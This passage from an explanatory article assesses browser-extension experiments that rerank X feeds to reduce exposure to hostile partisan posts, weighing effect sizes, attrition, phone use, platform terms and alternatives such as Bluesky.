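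Posts from private accounts, which only approved followers can see on X, pose a harder problem. If one appeared in a participant's feed, the extension could send it to the backend, which might then offer it to a stranger. That would break the guide's rule against exposing private material, but Piccardi and colleagues don't explain in the guide or the preprint whether or how the 2024 system excluded these posts. The safest solution would be for the extension to discard them before sending anything to the backend.

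## How well does the method work, and what still depends on the platform?

The 2024 experiment tested whether the software could substantially change what people saw on X, and whether the researchers could then detect an effect on them. The team ran two trials side by side, one reducing participants' exposure to AAPA posts and the other increasing it. Participants rated supporters of the opposing party on a feeling thermometer, a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), in the final survey and in questions placed in the feed. In the 2024 preprint, Piccardi and colleagues report these differences between treated and control groups, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

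| | Reduced exposure | Increased exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who finished | 727 | 529 |
| AAPA posts seen | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth, final survey | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth, in the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, in the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
| Sadness, in the feed | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |

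Warmth moved in the expected direction in all four comparisons. In the published version, Piccardi and colleagues also report shifts of two points in each direction, and they detected no difference between Democrats and Republicans.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The team chose its sample sizes to have a 95% chance of detecting effects of 2 and 2.5 degrees. But the final survey's intervals extend about 2 degrees on either side of each estimate, and a trial that imprecise has only about a 50% chance of detecting effects of that size. Effects detected in such a trial tend to be overestimated, so the true shift may be smaller than two degrees. The whole result is harder to attribute to chance, because two separate groups moved in opposite directions.

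The preprint and the published paper appear to differ on whether people's use of X changed. In the preprint, the team found no significant change in time spent or in likes. ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart* says that in the published results, the reduced-exposure group spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* also reports lower use. If use did fall, some of the added warmth may have come from reading less of X rather than from reading different posts.

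### Why the two changes in exposure differ

The software hid almost all hostile posts from one group but raised the other group's exposure to them by less than a quarter. The gap is partly due to the extension's lack of access to the platform's full inventory of posts, but the researchers also chose to insert only about one post for every 30.

Many of the inserted posts probably went unseen because they landed further down than people scrolled. Participants viewed 158 posts a day on average, and about 10.6% of their feed was AAPA, so they saw roughly 17 AAPA posts a day. A 23.1% increase would add about four, yet the backend inserted 10.9 a day. In the other trial, the backend moved down 85.4 posts a day, about five times the 17 or so that participants would normally have seen.

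Chenyan Jia told Northeastern University that "we didn't remove anything" and that the team was cautious because of possible censorship concerns. That is accurate, but exposure fell by 91.2%, which is close to removal in practice.

The smaller change in exposure affected warmth about as much as the larger one. If warmth had changed in proportion to the percentage change in exposure, the increase would have lowered it by about half a degree instead of 2.48. The inserted posts may have had a stronger effect because the backend picked them from the highest-scoring ones available. The difference could also be due to chance, since half a degree lies within the confidence interval. Either way, researchers cannot use the experiment to predict how people would react if X itself promoted hostile posts by a given amount.

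### What two degrees mean

In their commentary in Science, Allen and Tucker ask what a shift of two points out of 100 means in practice. Piccardi and colleagues compare it to about three years of rising affective polarization in the United States. The comparison makes the effect easier to picture, but it suggests a more lasting change than the evidence supports. The national trend built up over decades, while the team surveyed participants the day after a week of treatment.

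Other attempts to reduce partisan animosity have produced larger shifts on the feeling thermometer, averaging 5.4 degrees in a meta-analysis cited by Stray and colleagues. But most of those attempts were one-off exercises whose effects may fade, while a platform could keep a different ranking running indefinitely.

Allen and Tucker also suggest two reasons why this experiment found an effect when the 2020 Meta studies did not. Piccardi's team targeted individual posts by their content, whereas the Meta studies changed broader features, such as whether the feed was chronological. X also moderated posts less in 2024 than Facebook and Instagram did in 2020. If looser moderation is the main reason, reranking posts with the same extension might have little effect on a site that already limits hostile posts.

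### A larger test on three platforms

Stray and colleagues published the results of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge in March 2026. They had invited researchers to propose ranking algorithms and asked a panel of academics to judge the entries. From September 2024 to February 2025, they tested three of the entries and two algorithms of their own on X, Facebook and Reddit. Two of the five algorithms moved up constructive posts, and one of these also moved down insults and outrage. The third replaced political posts with ones that challenged party stereotypes, the fourth replaced them with ones likely to interest both Democrats and Republicans, and the fifth added news.

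For all five algorithms together, an index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations (p < 0.05). The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Part of this came from people cooling toward their own party, so warmth toward the other party rose by less than 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues call the 1.5 degrees similar to the 2.1 degrees in Piccardi's experiment, but Piccardi's figure covers only feelings toward the other party.

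Two algorithms had significant effects by themselves, the one that moved constructive posts up and toxic posts down (0.042 standard deviations) and the one that added news (0.044). The team found no significant effect on support for partisan violence, empathy, well-being or knowledge of the news. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the sites (0.038 standard deviations, p < 0.01). Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X, whereas ScienceBlog reports a drop for the 2024 experiment.

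The challenge shows that the technique can work for months and on platforms other than X. Its confirmation of the 2024 result is only partly independent, because Michael Bernstein and Martin Saveski coauthored both studies. Joshua Tucker, who praised the method in Science, also judged the challenge and coauthored its paper.

Keeping participants was difficult. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and entered the analysis. Only 3,739 answered the last survey, though the team had planned for as many as 12,000. Departures in the first week should not distort the comparison between the groups, because nobody's feed changed during the first 14 days. Later departures could have, but the team found no difference in dropout rates. The people who stayed may still be unusual, since most left before the end.

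An experiment on this scale also requires far more resources than the released code. Stray and colleagues thank 11 engineers and list eight funders. Technical problems delayed three of the algorithms. A software fault also made the counts of viewed Facebook posts unreliable before September, so the team had to replace a planned measure of engagement.

### Phones and willing volunteers

Neither extension could change the feed in a phone app, and Stray and colleagues say most social media use takes place on phones. In the preprint, Piccardi and colleagues say they instructed participants to use X daily and only through its website, but an extension in a desktop browser cannot detect whether someone also opens the app.

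If a participant in the reduced-exposure group did half of their reading on a phone, the 91.2% reduction would shrink to about 46% across everything they read, and the measured effect would probably shrink too. Researchers could ask about phone use in the final survey and estimate how much it had diluted the treatment. Stray and colleagues recruited people who said that at least 30% of their social media use was on a desktop computer, so much of their reading could still have been unaltered.

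The volunteers also differ from other X users. About two-thirds of those who finished the 2024 experiment were Democrats, and all had agreed to install software that read their feeds. To correct for some of these differences, Piccardi and colleagues calculated weights that make the sample resemble the Pew Research Center's estimates of X users' party, education and race. The weights cannot correct for other differences, such as how willing people are to let researchers see their feeds.

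### How X and other users react

X's algorithm learns from what people do, so reranking may change the posts that X sends next. If participants see fewer hostile posts, they have fewer chances to reply to them, and X may start to recommend other material. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* describes a possible feedback loop. Democrats often reply to posts that conflict with their values, and the algorithm may treat those replies as a sign of interest and recommend more such posts. The evidence fits this account, but nobody has yet tested it experimentally.

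A loop like this would make the treatment drift over time, probably more in a six-month study than in a ten-day one. The extension receives X's original selection of posts before changing anything, so researchers can check for this by scoring those posts in the treated and control groups and seeing whether the scores diverge over time. If the scores diverged, the measured effect would include X's response as well as the researchers' reranking.

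An extension also changes only the participants' own feeds. Their friends still see the usual ranking, and people who write hostile posts lose too few readers to notice. This limits bias in the comparison, because treated participants have little influence on the control group. However, the method can't measure what would happen if X reranked everyone's feed.

Stray and colleagues expect the benefits to be larger if the feeds of whole communities change. They argue that less polarized users share less polarizing material, and that journalists and politicians would adapt to a ranking that rewarded constructive posts. This is plausible but untested, and some people might instead learn to word hostile posts so that the classifier missed them. To test this, researchers would in practice need to work with the platform or use one that is open to outside changes.

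### When the site changes

X can break an extension by redesigning its website. Najafi, Uluturk and Varol (2026), in *Social-Annotate*, point out that tools which depend on a page's structure often fail silently, and that researchers find it hard to spot the missing data afterwards. Their extension repairs itself. When the page changes, a large language model reads the new code and proposes new selectors, the patterns the extension uses to find parts of a page. The system tests them in a real browser by filling in and submitting a test survey, and a person must approve the repair before it takes effect.

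Najafi and colleagues tested the repairs on saved copies of X's pages from 2010, 2014, 2017, 2020 and 2026. The surveys worked on all five, and only the 2010 version lost some data, because the system could not extract the posts' dates.

New selectors could restore the survey questions in Piccardi's method, but they could not restore the reranking if X changed the address or format of the data its server sends. A coding agent might also repair the reranking, since the task is to find the posts in the new format and check that the edited feed still loads. For now, researchers can detect faults by watching for a sudden drop in the number of posts the extension captures each day.

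### Which companies can stop a study

Researchers who use an extension do not need X's help, but X can still object. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, note that a platform's terms may restrict automated data collection or changes to content even where the law allows them. In September 2023 X changed its terms to prohibit scraping (the automated copying of data from a site) without its written consent. X might well regard the automatic scrolling in the 2024 screening task as scraping. Participants' consent and approval from a review board would not settle such a dispute.

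In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers over similar work, a browser extension called Ad Observer that volunteers had installed to share the political ads they saw. The guide from Piccardi's team discusses terms of service only for mobile apps, so anyone planning a desktop study should check the platform's terms separately.

The law also varies from place to place. The 2024 experiment and the challenge both took place in the United States, and Condom-Tibau and colleagues note that the European Union's data protection rules set strict conditions on consent and on processing personal data. A European version of the experiment would have to justify processing posts by people who had never heard of the study, as well as the participants' own data.

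The method also relies on companies other than the platform. Piccardi's team distributed its extension through Google's Chrome Web Store and scored posts with a model from OpenAI. Stray and colleagues used Google's Perspective classifiers for two of their algorithms, and Jigsaw, the Google unit that developed the classifiers, partly funded those two groups. None of the three sites they tested belongs to Google, but researchers running a similar experiment on YouTube would depend on the company they were studying. They could reduce that dependence by running open-weight models on their own servers, but most participants would still need a browser and an extension store.

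### Existing settings and open platforms

Researchers can also run a simpler experiment with a platform's own settings. For a study published in Nature in 2026, Gauthier and colleagues paid X users to keep either the algorithmic or the chronological feed. Stray and colleagues summarize the results as mixed for engagement and political opinions, with no change in affective polarization.

This does not contradict Piccardi's result, because switching to a chronological feed changes much more than the number of hostile posts. Researchers who use X's existing settings avoid most of the software problems and can include people who read X on their phones. But they can compare only the feeds X offers, and cannot change one kind of post while leaving the rest alone.

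Open platforms give researchers more control. Bluesky runs on the AT Protocol, a public set of technical rules, and outsiders can build their own feeds, apps and moderation services. Condom-Tibau and colleagues propose using these components for experiments, and some researchers have tested alternative feeds during major political events. A researcher who runs a Bluesky feed can choose and rank its posts directly, without intercepting anything, and the same feed can work on phones and computers. This removes several of the extension's worst problems, including the hidden inventory and the need to reverse-engineer the site.

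Researchers would still have to keep up with changes in the platform's technology and persuade people to use the experimental feed, and participants could switch to another feed at any time. Bluesky's users and posts differ from X's, so an experiment on Bluesky could show in general terms how ranking affects people, but it could not measure how X's algorithm affects its users.
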